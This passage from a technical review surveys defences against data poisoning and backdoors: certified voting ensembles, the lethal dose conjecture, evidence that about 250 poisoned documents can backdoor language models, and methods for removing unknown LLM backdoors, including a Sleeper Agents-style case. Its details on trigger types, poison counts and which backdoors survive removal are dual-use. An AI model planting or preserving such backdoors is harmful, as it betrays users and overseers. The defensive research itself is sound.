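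Suppose 1,000 models vote on an image, with 620 for "deer", 310 for "truck" and 70 for other classes. The most that one poisoned example can do is turn a vote for "deer" into a vote for "truck", which narrows the gap of 310 by two. After 155 such changes, each class has 465 votes. In general, if the leading class has a votes and the runner-up has b, the number of changes that cannot alter the answer is

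(a − b) / 2, rounded down

where the defender first subtracts 1 from the gap if the runner-up would win a tie. The image therefore tolerates 154 or 155 added or removed examples, depending on the tie rule.

Replacing an example can change two votes, because it removes the original from one part and the altered version, which has a different hash, may end up in another. The prediction for the same image is therefore guaranteed against at most 77 replacements. Stamping a trigger on existing images counts as replacement, while contributing new documents to a dataset only adds examples.

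The proof assumes the worst, that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of the model trained on it. It makes no assumption about the trigger, the labels or the kind of model. It also works when the data at hand are already poisoned: if they differ from the clean data by no more than the tolerated number of changes, training on the clean data would have given the same answer. The defender needs no clean samples and, unlike with filters that need an assumed poisoning rate, doesn't have to decide how many examples to remove. (Christiano and colleagues' runtime defence also takes a vote, but among predictions learned from the suspect model's own answers.)

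For an input with a trigger, the certificate guarantees the answer that the models would have given to the same triggered input without the poisoning. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that this stops a backdoor only if the trigger doesn't already fool a clean model. A natural backdoor, which fools even a clean model, would still work. Researchers also usually calculate certificates for ordinary test inputs, and the vote on a triggered input could be closer.

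### What the guarantee costs

The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of added or removed examples at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
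| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

An ensemble of k models can never certify more than k/2 changes, so a large guarantee needs many models, each trained on little data. This works for handwritten digits, where each of 3,000 models trains on about 20 images and is right only half the time, but their vote is right 93 per cent of the time. Photographs are harder to learn, and the ensemble of 50 models reaches 70 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 92 per cent for the ordinary networks in Qi and colleagues' tests. Its guarantee covers nine changes, far fewer than the 125 to 150 poisoned images that attackers used in the filtering experiments.

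Wang and Feizi found that accuracy on a version of ImageNet with small images fell from 52.5 per cent with a single network to 35.9 per cent with three and 18.3 per cent with 16. Sixteen networks can certify a prediction against at most eight changes in a dataset of 1.28 million images. Computing time was less of a problem because Wang and Feizi made each network narrower. Training all 16 took less time than training the single large one, though classifying images took up to eight times as long.

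The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn general visual features from all the images and use its own part of the training data only for the labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's version for this case tolerates 392 changed labels and keeps 89 per cent accuracy. But the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who adds a trigger to the training images.

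Voting often protects against more poisoned examples than the certified number, because one poisoned example rarely gives an attacker control of a whole model. When Wang and Feizi poisoned 1,281 images with a one-pixel trigger, the attack success rate was 67 per cent for a single network and 0.4 per cent for 16 voting models. With a 16-by-16-pixel patch, however, 384 poisoned images were enough for a 97 per cent success rate against the same kind of ensemble. This extra protection therefore depends on the trigger, and the guarantee covers all triggers only up to the small certified number.

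### Better ways to divide the data and count the votes

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, give each model a small random sample of the data instead of a fixed part. This is called bagging. If an attacker has replaced 100 of the 60,000 MNIST images and each model trains on 100 random draws, the share of models that see no poison is about

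(1 − 100/60,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.85

At worst, the other 15 per cent all switch from the leading class to the runner-up, narrowing the gap by about 31 percentage points, so any prediction with a larger gap is safe. With 1,000 models, Jia and colleagues certified correct answers for 91.1 per cent of test images against 100 poisoned examples. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the defender estimates the vote from a limited number of random samples.

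Replacing an example counts as one change in bagging, because the sampling ignores what an example contains, but as two in DPA. This makes the two methods hard to compare. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, report that DPA certifies over 46 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images against ten poisoned examples, while methods like bagging certify less than 40 per cent. That comparison assumes the poisoned examples are added. If they replace existing examples instead, they count as 20 changes in DPA, and its figure falls to about 34 per cent.

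Finite aggregation, their own method, trains the models on overlapping sets of data. For example, it divides the data into 1,600 small parts and trains 1,600 models on 32 parts each. Each model is still trained on a fiftieth of the data, as with 50 separate parts, and each example still affects a fiftieth of the models. But the 32 models that share an example rarely all vote for the leading class, and the attacker gains less from changing the votes of those that don't. The defender can calculate how much the attacker could gain from each part, which gives a tighter bound.

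*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses votes that DPA wastes, such as those of the 70 models in the deer example that voted for neither "deer" nor "truck". In a second round, every model chooses between these two classes according to the scores it gave them. If 60 of the 70 score "deer" higher, the result is 680 to 320, and the attacker needs about 180 changes instead of 155 to reverse it. The attacker could instead change which classes reach the second round, so Rezaei and colleagues calculate how many changes each strategy needs and certify the smaller number.

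The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each method classifies correctly and certifies when each network trains on a fiftieth of the data.

| Method | Networks trained | Up to 5 changes | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.1 | 46.4 | 19.4 |
| Finite aggregation | 1,600 | 61.3 | 50.3 | 19.9 |
| Finite aggregation with a run-off | 1,600 | 62.6 | 52.6 | 22.0 |
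| DPA with 16 networks per part and a run-off | 800 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 27.5 |

Rezaei and colleagues also report 47.6 per cent at 20 changes for DPA with a run-off and 32 networks per part. This figure looks odd, because increasing the number of networks per part from 16 to 32 made almost no difference on traffic signs (58.0 and 58.4 per cent). If that figure is excluded, the successors improve on DPA by a few percentage points, and none of them tolerates many more than 20 changes on CIFAR-10.

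### The lethal dose conjecture

A limit on every possible defence may explain why progress has been slow. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the best learning method needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. With more poison than this, a typical sample of n examples would contain at least one poisoned example.

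They prove the conjecture for three idealised problems, but it remains unproved in general. In one problem, m equally common inputs are unrelated, so a model can only memorise the answer for each. It needs on the order of m examples before it is likely to have seen a particular input. An attacker has to relabel only the roughly N/m copies of that input. The other two problems are matching groups of examples to their labels and separating overlapping clusters of points.

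If it is true, DPA is already close to the best possible. A defender who puts n examples in each part gets N/n models, and the vote tolerates poisoning in a fixed fraction of them. Larger guarantees would then have to come from models that learn from less data. To test this, Wang, Levine and Feizi trained the networks on copies of the images altered in more varied ways. This roughly doubled the number of changes that DPA tolerated on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs, with about the same accuracy.

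Like the certificates above, the conjecture concerns an attack on one input. An attacker who wants to change many predictions has to make the same poisoned examples work for all of them. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore calculates how many predictions can change at once. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overestimate the power of such broad attacks. Having to use the same poisoned examples for many inputs probably limits backdoors less than other kinds of poisoning, because the trigger gives all the attacked inputs something in common.

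### Smoothing and differential privacy

Randomised smoothing trains many models on copies of the data with random noise added, so that the noise drowns out small changes by an attacker. Weber and colleagues applied this to backdoors in 2020 with a method called RAB. Levine and Feizi, who developed a competing method, explain that RAB's guarantee limits the total change to all pixels in the training set, measured as a distance. This restricts the trigger's size as well as the number of poisoned images. An attacker who alters 100 images can change each one only a tenth as much as if they altered a single image. On a set of 13,007 handwritten digits, the largest change RAB could guarantee against was equivalent to changing two pixels. Even a small visible patch on a few images would exceed this, and the guarantee doesn't cover changed labels.

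Differential privacy limits the influence of each example and makes no assumption about the trigger. A training method is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. For r examples, the factor is e^(rε). With ε = 0.1, ten poisoned examples can make a bad result at most 2.7 times as likely, but with 100, the limit rises to about 22,000 times, which is no protection. A smaller ε requires more noise in training and usually reduces accuracy.

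Jia and colleagues report that a defence based on differential privacy and two based on smoothing certified no images against 100 poisoned examples, even on the easy task of telling a handwritten 1 from a 7. Voting therefore gives by far the strongest known guarantees when the attacker can make any changes to a limited number of examples.

### Rare but useful examples

Suppose only 20 documents in a large dataset describe a certain rare disease. If 20 documents can't change a model's answers, the model can't learn about the disease from them. In DPA, at most 20 models would be trained on these documents, and the others would outvote those models. The memorisation problem suggests that no defence can avoid this. An attacker who controls about 20 examples can falsify anything a model can learn only from 20 examples.

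Certificates apply to individual answers, so a system could report that its answer about a common illness tolerates 150 changes and its answer about the rare one tolerates two. A doctor could then check the second answer. This doesn't restore the lost knowledge, and a wrong answer could also win the vote by a wide margin because most of the models had no examples of the disease in their training data.

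A better solution is to use trusted data where they exist. Only data that an attacker might have changed need to be divided among the models, so every model can train on, for example, a medical textbook that somebody has checked. Similarly, Levine and Feizi let every model learn from all the images and divide only the labels. Rare knowledge that comes only from unchecked sources is still lost.

### How many poisoned examples should a defender expect?

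Researchers have usually described attacks by their poisoning rate, the percentage of the data that is poisoned, as *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) does. For a large language model, even a low rate means a lot of text. To poison 0.1 per cent of a dataset with 260 billion tokens, an attacker would have to supply about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. This suggests that larger models are safer, because their larger datasets dilute the poison.

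Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard amount, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data and trained each combination three times. In the poisoned documents, meaningless text followed the trigger, so a successful attack would make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

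They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably worse. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250, perplexity rose by over 200 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Larger models learn more from each example, which may cancel out this dilution.

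The team also planted a backdoor that made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, and varied the poisoning rate between 0.1 and 5 per cent. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

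The number of poisoned examples is therefore a better measure than the rate for these attacks. It tracks the attacker's effort more closely, since writing 250 web pages takes the same work however large the dataset is. A defender who assumes a fixed rate would also expect too much protection from adding clean data.

This holds less clearly for images. In Wang and Feizi's tests with the large patch, a single network with 32 poisoned images among 1.28 million had an attack success rate of 70 per cent. Sixteen smaller networks, each with an average of eight poisoned images among about 80,000, together had a rate of 84 per cent. Although the networks differed in size, the proportion of poisoned images seems to have mattered here.

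The figure of 250 also comes from simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complicated ones need more poisoned examples. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the switch to German. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication yet.

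*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines the effect of later training, though it gives the amount of poison as a rate instead of a number of documents. One type of poison, at a rate of 0.1 per cent, still had an effect after a final stage of reinforcement learning. A model with 4 billion parameters took the unwanted action at least once in 32 attempts on 12.5 per cent of requests, compared with 1.3 per cent for a model with 0.6 billion. Another type of poison had almost no effect at any model size. Some backdoors can apparently survive later training, but a defender shouldn't assume that any 250 documents will produce a working backdoor in a finished assistant.

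According to the lethal dose conjecture, the number of poisoned examples that can be tolerated grows in proportion to the dataset, as long as the task doesn't become harder to learn. Extra data does little to help ordinary training tolerate poisoning, but it might help a defence that divides the data.

### Certificates for language models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends DPA to models that generate text. The method fine-tunes many copies of one language model on separate parts of the fine-tuning data, and the copies vote on each token. Every copy must wait for the winning token before continuing, because a different token would change everything that follows. The copies can also vote on whole phrases, which is faster, but the votes are then split among many slightly different wordings.

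A change in the output's wording is often harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how many changes an attacker needs to produce one particular harmful output. Suppose 20 models give 12 votes to the leading token, 6 to the runner-up and 2 to the harmful one. An attacker needs four changes to make the runner-up win, but six to make the harmful token win. The guarantee against a specific harm can therefore be larger than the guarantee against any change in the output.

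In their largest test, they divided 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the system choose a different tool, which is almost the maximum of 250 possible with 500 models. The system chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model without fine-tuning. A certified answer can still be wrong, because the certificate proves only that poisoning did not cause the error. Each response took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model, though running the copies on many processors at once would reduce the time.

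The guarantees were much smaller when Ghitu and Wicker trained models on human preferences between answers. They used only 20 copies and tested up to nine changes. At nine changes, the basic vote guaranteed the first token of the response for between 10 and 46 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. A run-off raised this to between 42 and 62 per cent. Against actual attacks that poisoned 10 per cent of the data, the vote did far better than its certificates guaranteed, cutting the highest attack success rate from 49 to 6 per cent.

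Ghitu and Wicker's certificate covers only the fine-tuning data, so the 249 changes in the tool test are not comparable to the 250 pretraining documents in Souly and colleagues' study. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining would be in every copy, and they could all vote for the attacker's answer. The voting argument applies to prompts that contain a trigger, but Ghitu and Wicker measured their guarantees on ordinary prompts and describe triggered backdoors as an open problem.

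To certify an answer against 250 added pretraining documents, a defender would need at least 500 models trained on separate data, and almost all of them would have to agree. If the defender divided the 260 billion tokens used for the 13-billion-parameter model, each model would get about 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original. A vote among such small models could not replace the large one, because they would lack most of its abilities.

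## Can a defence rely only on what makes a backdoor work?

A defender who can't accept the limits of certificates has to assume something about the attack. Ideally, the attacker could break the assumption only by weakening the backdoor. Researchers have tried two assumptions of this kind. For image data, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger influences the trained model more than any other feature. For language models, several teams assume that different backdoors use the same internal mechanisms. If so, a defender can remove an unknown backdoor by planting a known one and then removing the known one.

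### The trigger as the strongest feature

A trigger can be an ordinary feature, so Khaddaj and colleagues search for the most influential feature instead of an unnatural one, and remove the training examples that contain it.

In their definition, a feature is any property that an input either has or lacks, such as a red square in the corner. The feature's support is the set of training examples that have it. Let g(k) be the average output on an example with the feature after the model has trained on exactly k other examples with it. The output here is the classification margin, which measures how strongly the model prefers the label in the dataset, right or wrong, to the other labels. The strength of the feature at k is

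s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because an extra photo of it makes a model noticeably better at recognising the breed, while an extra photo with grass in it changes almost nothing.

Suppose p training examples contain the trigger, and the defender trains many models, each on a random share α of the data. Each model then sees about αp triggered examples. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that

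s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_other(αp) + δ

for some positive δ and every other feature that also has p examples.

They base this assumption on the attack's success. A model trained without poison should rarely give triggered inputs the attacker's label, so g(0) is low, while a working backdoor requires g(p) to be high. So g must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p. They add that if another feature with equally many examples were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the attacker's.

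This argument shows that the trigger is strong for some number of examples, but the method measures strength only at αp, where the curve may already be flat. The argument also doesn't rule out a stronger feature that the defender wants to keep. In a clean dataset, the strongest feature might be a rare dog breed, and the filter would delete the photos the model learns it from.

### Finding the heaviest block

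A defender can't compute g without knowing which feature to look for. Khaddaj and colleagues solve this with datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. The defender trains many models on random halves of the data and records each model's output on each example z. For each z, the defender then fits a list of weights w_z, one for every training example, so that the weights of the examples in a half add up to a prediction of the output on z. The weight of example j estimates how much training on j raises the output on z.

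If these predictions are accurate, the strength of a feature is approximately the average, over the examples z that have it, of

(average weight in w_z of examples with the feature) − (average weight in w_z of examples without it)

The weights form a table with a row and a column for every training example (50,000 of each for CIFAR-10). Training on one poisoned image makes the model more likely to give the attacker's label to other poisoned images, so the weights are large where poisoned rows meet poisoned columns. The defender looks for the p examples whose block of cells has the largest sum, after correcting for examples that have large weights everywhere. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this block contains exactly the poisoned examples if the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin.

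The search is NP-hard, and in practice an exact solution takes too long for a large dataset. A commercial solver needed several days for a single attempt. The defender also doesn't know p. Khaddaj and colleagues instead use a shortcut, although the proof covers only the exact search. They start with a random selection of k examples and swap examples in and out as long as the sum grows, then repeat this 1,000 times for each of several values of k. Examples that often end up in the final selections get high scores, and the defender removes the top 10 per cent.

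### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

The table shows the percentage of triggered images that a network classified correctly after each filter had cleaned the training data. Without an attack, about 86% would be normal. The last two attacks do not distort the images to make them harder to learn.

| Attack | Poisoned | No filter | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Jin and colleagues | Strongest feature |
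|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 19.9 | 19.7 | 31.0 | 20.2 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| 2. Dirty-label | 5% | 12.9 | 12.9 | 13.6 | no result | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| 3. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 49.6 | 48.9 | 78.2 | 45.3 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| 4. Dirty-label | 5% | 10.7 | 10.8 | 13.3 | no result | 85.2 | 83.7 |
| 5. Clean-label | 1.5% | 75.6 | 82.8 | 85.4 | 80.7 | 85.9 | 83.7 |
| 6. Clean-label | 5% | 41.9 | 51.1 | 85.6 | 51.2 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
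| 7. Clean-label, undistorted | 5% | 71.7 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 77.0 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| 8. Clean-label, undistorted | 10% | 52.1 | 56.8 | 71.9 | 52.3 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

The strongest-feature filter worked against all eight attacks. But the clustering method by Jin and colleagues did slightly better on the first six, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points for the new filter. The new filter was clearly better only on the eighth attack. One would expect clustering to struggle there, because the attack uses undistorted, correctly labelled pictures, which are useful for learning the ordinary task. The new assumption therefore helps mostly against this type of attack.

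The table doesn't show how much computation the defence takes or how much clean data it discards. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment. They also had to decide how much data to remove. If 1.5 per cent of the images are poisoned and the filter removes 10 per cent, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 removed images are clean. They removed 20 per cent for the second attack because it poisoned more images, but a real defender would not know how many images were poisoned.

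The second attack also violated the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature. To test this assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to estimate the trigger's strength on every image, then measured how well the estimate separated poisoned from clean images. The AUROC was at least 0.97 for seven attacks but only 0.61 for the second. Each half of the data still contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the backdoor to work as well as it ever would. Adding more poisoned images made no difference, so the measured strength was almost zero.

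Training on 30 per cent of the data instead of half raised the AUROC to 0.99. A real defender couldn't have measured this improvement, because doing so requires knowing which images are poisoned. They could try several fractions of the data as a precaution, but each would require training another 100,000 networks. So although the method assumes nothing about what the trigger looks like, it still depends on the number of poisoned examples. All eight attacks were standard, so the results are little evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker who knows the defence.

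### Removing an unknown backdoor with a known one

Nobody can train 100,000 large language models to check one dataset, so defenders need another approach. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors in language models persisted through ordinary safety training, including both fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

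Later work found that training aimed at the backdoor itself can succeed. *Simulate and Eliminate* retrains the model to answer triggered prompts normally. This works when the defender knows the trigger, and the method adds another stage for unknown triggers. In several newer methods, the defender can choose a trigger instead.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, the defender suspects that some trigger makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. The defender first plants a backdoor with the same effect, using the trigger "BadMagic" and 200 examples. This training also includes ordinary refusals so that the model stays safe without the trigger. The defender then trains the model to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic". The two steps took less than nine minutes in total on one graphics processor for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

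The researchers expected this to weaken the unknown backdoor too, because they had found that different triggers change a model's activations in similar ways. They averaged each trigger's change in each layer over 50 prompts, then compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, and between 0.6 and 0.8 for a word and a writing style.

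These similarities could arise simply because both triggers lead to similar answers. To test this, the researchers compared both triggers with a jailbreak suffix. Even when all three produced nearly the same answers, the two triggers resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix. This is evidence that the two triggers share a mechanism, though the comparison used only 16 prompts.

In the main tests, the attacker added 200 poisoned examples to 20,000 clean ones. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after the defence, and the change in the general helpfulness score (out of 10).

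| Model | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.8 → 1.0 | 92.9 → 7.1 | 77.8 → 2.0 | +0.14 to +0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.8 → 1.0 | 87.9 → 3.0 | 74.7 → 1.0 | −0.13 to +0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 → 0.0 | 86.9 → 1.0 | 54.5 → 0.0 | −0.59 to −0.44 |

Extra training on refusals explains only part of the drop. When the researchers trained the Llama model on refusals without planting anything, the three attacks still worked 58, 88 and 24 per cent of the time.

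The figures for writing styles need some caution, because the tests count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. Rewriting harmful requests in a biblical style avoided a refusal 72 to 86 per cent of the time, even in models where nobody had planted that style as a trigger. Some of the attack success for the Shakespearean style may also come from the odd wording rather than the backdoor.

The method also removed three unknown backdoors from one model at once, leaving success rates of at most 4 per cent. It worked on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters too. In another test, the trigger made models give wrong answers to mathematics problems. The method raised the Llama model's accuracy on triggered problems from 2 to 70.5 per cent, almost matching the model's 72 per cent without the trigger. It raised Mistral's accuracy on triggered problems to 46 per cent, but lowered its accuracy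 on ordinary problems from 53.5 to 45.5 per cent.

The method works much less well if the defender guesses the wrong objective. The researchers planted a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user, while the unknown backdoor stopped it from refusing. After the removal step, the unknown backdoor still worked 62 per cent of the time in Llama, 48 per cent in Qwen and 84 per cent in Mistral. So the defender has to know what the attacker wants, as in *ToxScreen*. A defender who suspected that the capital-city model had a jailbreak backdoor would probably plant the wrong dummy, because its backdoor makes it agree with the user.

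### When removal spreads to other backdoors

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested which backdoors disappear together. They planted eight backdoors in each of four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One pair switched the output to French or German, another made the text positive or negative, a third produced the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and the last changed the text to upper or lower case. Each trigger was three rare words, and each backdoor's poisoned examples made up 1 per cent of the training data.

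To remove one backdoor, they trained the model briefly on ordinary text. They inserted its trigger into 1 per cent of the passages and left the rest of each passage unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed the case also removed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers had no such effect, so the model had not simply forgotten the backdoors.

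The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception and still worked almost every time after Bouger and colleagues removed backdoors of other kinds. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor, however, did weaken some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that producing one fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than changing the way the model writes.

Bouger and colleagues also studied two Gaperon models from earlier work by Lasnier and colleagues. These models already contained French and German backdoors, and Bouger and colleagues planted the other six later. Removing either language backdoor also removed the other, as one would expect if both use the model's normal language components. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the lower-case backdoor also weakened both language backdoors. This result is the most relevant to a defender who receives a finished model, because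 removing a newer backdoor weakened ones that were already there.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each component of the network shifts when training removes a backdoor. Let dᵢ(c) be the average change in the activations of component c on triggered prompts when they remove backdoor i. The distance between two removals is

Σ |dᵢ(c) − dⱼ(c)|

summed over all components. When removing one backdoor shifted the network in nearly the same way as removing another, the second backdoor usually stopped working as well. The rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 for Gaperon. A defender can't use the measure to check for an unknown backdoor, because it requires the trigger and a model from which someone has already removed that backdoor. The correlation also doesn't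 prove that a shared mechanism caused the transfer, since any successful removal is likely to change the network in somewhat similar ways.

Removing the backdoors barely reduced the models' abilities. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the Qwen models scored within a point of models that had received the same training without triggers. Planting and removing the backdoors together lowered the smaller Qwen model's score from 60.3 to about 54 and the larger one's from 74.7 to about 70, but almost all of this loss occurred while Bouger and colleagues were planting them.

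All the triggers in the main tests were groups of three strange words, so the models may have learned to ignore such groups instead of unlearning a mechanism. Bouger and colleagues tried one trigger of a different form, a row of ten owl emojis that made the text positive. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They tested only this pair, which was not among those with the strongest transfer in the original test.

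### Merging the attacker's trigger with the defender's

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, try to make backdoors share a mechanism rather than assuming they already do. The defender controls fine-tuning but does not know the attacker's trigger or objective. The defender adds four triggers, such as "mn" and "bb", each to 1 per cent of the training examples, and replaces the answers in those examples with strings of random words. Training on these examples together with the attacker's is supposed to merge all the triggers into a general signal for abnormal behaviour.

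The defender then needs 128 clean examples to break this association. For each one, training lowers

ordinary loss − λ · log σ(P(normal answer) / P(random words))

where both probabilities are for the prompt with a defensive trigger added, σ is the logistic function and λ is 0.1. The model learns to prefer the normal answer even when a trigger is present.

Kim and Lee tested attacks that poisoned 20 per cent of the 52,000 training examples. The trigger was a rare token, a sentence structure, an inserted sentence or the style of text rewritten by another language model, and it caused either insults or refusals. In Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, the attacks worked between 36 and 96 per cent of the time without the defence and at most 3.7 per cent of the time with it. The phrase "As my personal assistant," also lost nearly all its effect as a trigger.

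The defended Qwen3 8B answered between 77 and 89 per cent of ordinary requests correctly, depending on the attack, compared with 90 per cent for a model trained on clean data. For Llama 2 7B, the range was 48 to 55 per cent, compared with 58. Kim and Lee describe the loss as small, but they mostly compare the defended models with attacked ones, which had already lost accuracy.

How well the defence works depends heavily on how many triggers the defender adds. The table shows the remaining attack success rate in per cent for Qwen3 1.7B when the attacker wants the model to produce insults.

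| Defensive triggers | Rare token | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 43.6 | 95.9 | 94.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 78.9 | 81.7 | 97.2 | 38.5 |

With six triggers, two of the attacks succeeded far more often than they had without any defence. Kim and Lee suspect that the model had learned to react to anything unusual in a prompt. Reducing the amount of defensive data also caused failures. When each defensive trigger appeared in 0.1 per cent of the examples instead of 1 per cent, the attack based on sentence structure still worked 83 per cent of the time in Llama 2 7B.

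Kim and Lee also tested planted answers that were ordinary sentences instead of random words. Attacks then worked up to 80 per cent of the time, and the share of ordinary requests answered correctly fell to between 16 and 39 per cent. They chose the final settings by measuring attack success, which a defender can't do without knowing the trigger.

The evidence for merging is mixed. After the model was trained on both sets of triggers, the defensive ones sometimes caused the attacker's behaviour, as expected if the two sets shared a mechanism. The defensive triggers also shifted the model's activations partly in the same directions as the attacker's triggers did. But in one insult test, replacing the attacker's rare token with a harmless nonsense word produced slightly more overlap than a defensive trigger did (0.47 versus 0.43). The evidence was clearer for triggers based on sentence structure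 or rewriting, where ordinary paraphrases overlapped less than defensive triggers.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, apply a similar idea to finished models, also without needing to know the objective. They plant two known backdoors in the suspect model and add a loss term that pulls their final-layer representations together. The unknown backdoor's trigger then tends to produce the planted answer instead of the attacker's, and further training replaces the planted answer with a normal one. For backdoors inserted by fine-tuning, the average attack success rate fell from at least 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

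This seems to conflict with the failure of the insulting dummy against jailbreaks. One possible reason is that Lin and colleagues force the backdoors together during training, while the simpler dummy method relies on whatever the backdoors already share. The tasks also differ. These attacks targeted a model that judges whether film reviews are positive, and a changed short answer may be easier to undo than disabled refusals.

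### Is a shared mechanism a weaker assumption?

These methods assume less about the form of the trigger than Neural Cleanse or Khilar's weight reading, because the defender doesn't have to describe or recover it. For example, a dummy word removed backdoors that responded to a writing style or a sentence structure. But the methods rely on other conditions, such as the right objective for the dummy backdoor or the right number of defensive triggers.

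A backdoor also doesn't need the shared mechanism to work. The fixed-sentence backdoors worked almost every time and still survived the removal of the others, so an attacker may avoid the shared mechanism without losing any effectiveness. The strongest-feature method is at least supported by an argument, though an incomplete one, that a weaker trigger makes a weaker attack. Bouger and colleagues offer only a correlation in support of shared mechanisms.

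In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) make the most direct attempt to locate such a mechanism. They found that undoing the attacker's changes to a model's attention left the backdoor intact, but undoing the changes to its MLPs, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time, removed it. The backdoor was stored redundantly and survived unless they undid the changes in at least twelve consecutive MLPs.

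Their defender plants six different backdoors in separate copies of the suspect model and trains a clean counterpart of each copy on the same clean data. Subtracting the weights of each pair leaves the change Δ caused by the poison. Each MLP channel, a small group of weights, then receives the score

average size of Δ + 0.01 × average agreement between the directions of Δ

across the six pairs. The defender resets the channels with the highest scores and fine-tunes the model on 200 clean examples.

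For backdoors that cause refusals, the average success rate of five attacks fell from 82 to 6.7 per cent in a model with 7 billion parameters, but only from 85 to 26.5 per cent in one with 13 billion. One of the five was modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, and its success rate fell from 63 to 8 per cent in the smaller model and from 83 to 27 per cent in the larger one. The models' general abilities changed little in the tests that Li and Kim report.

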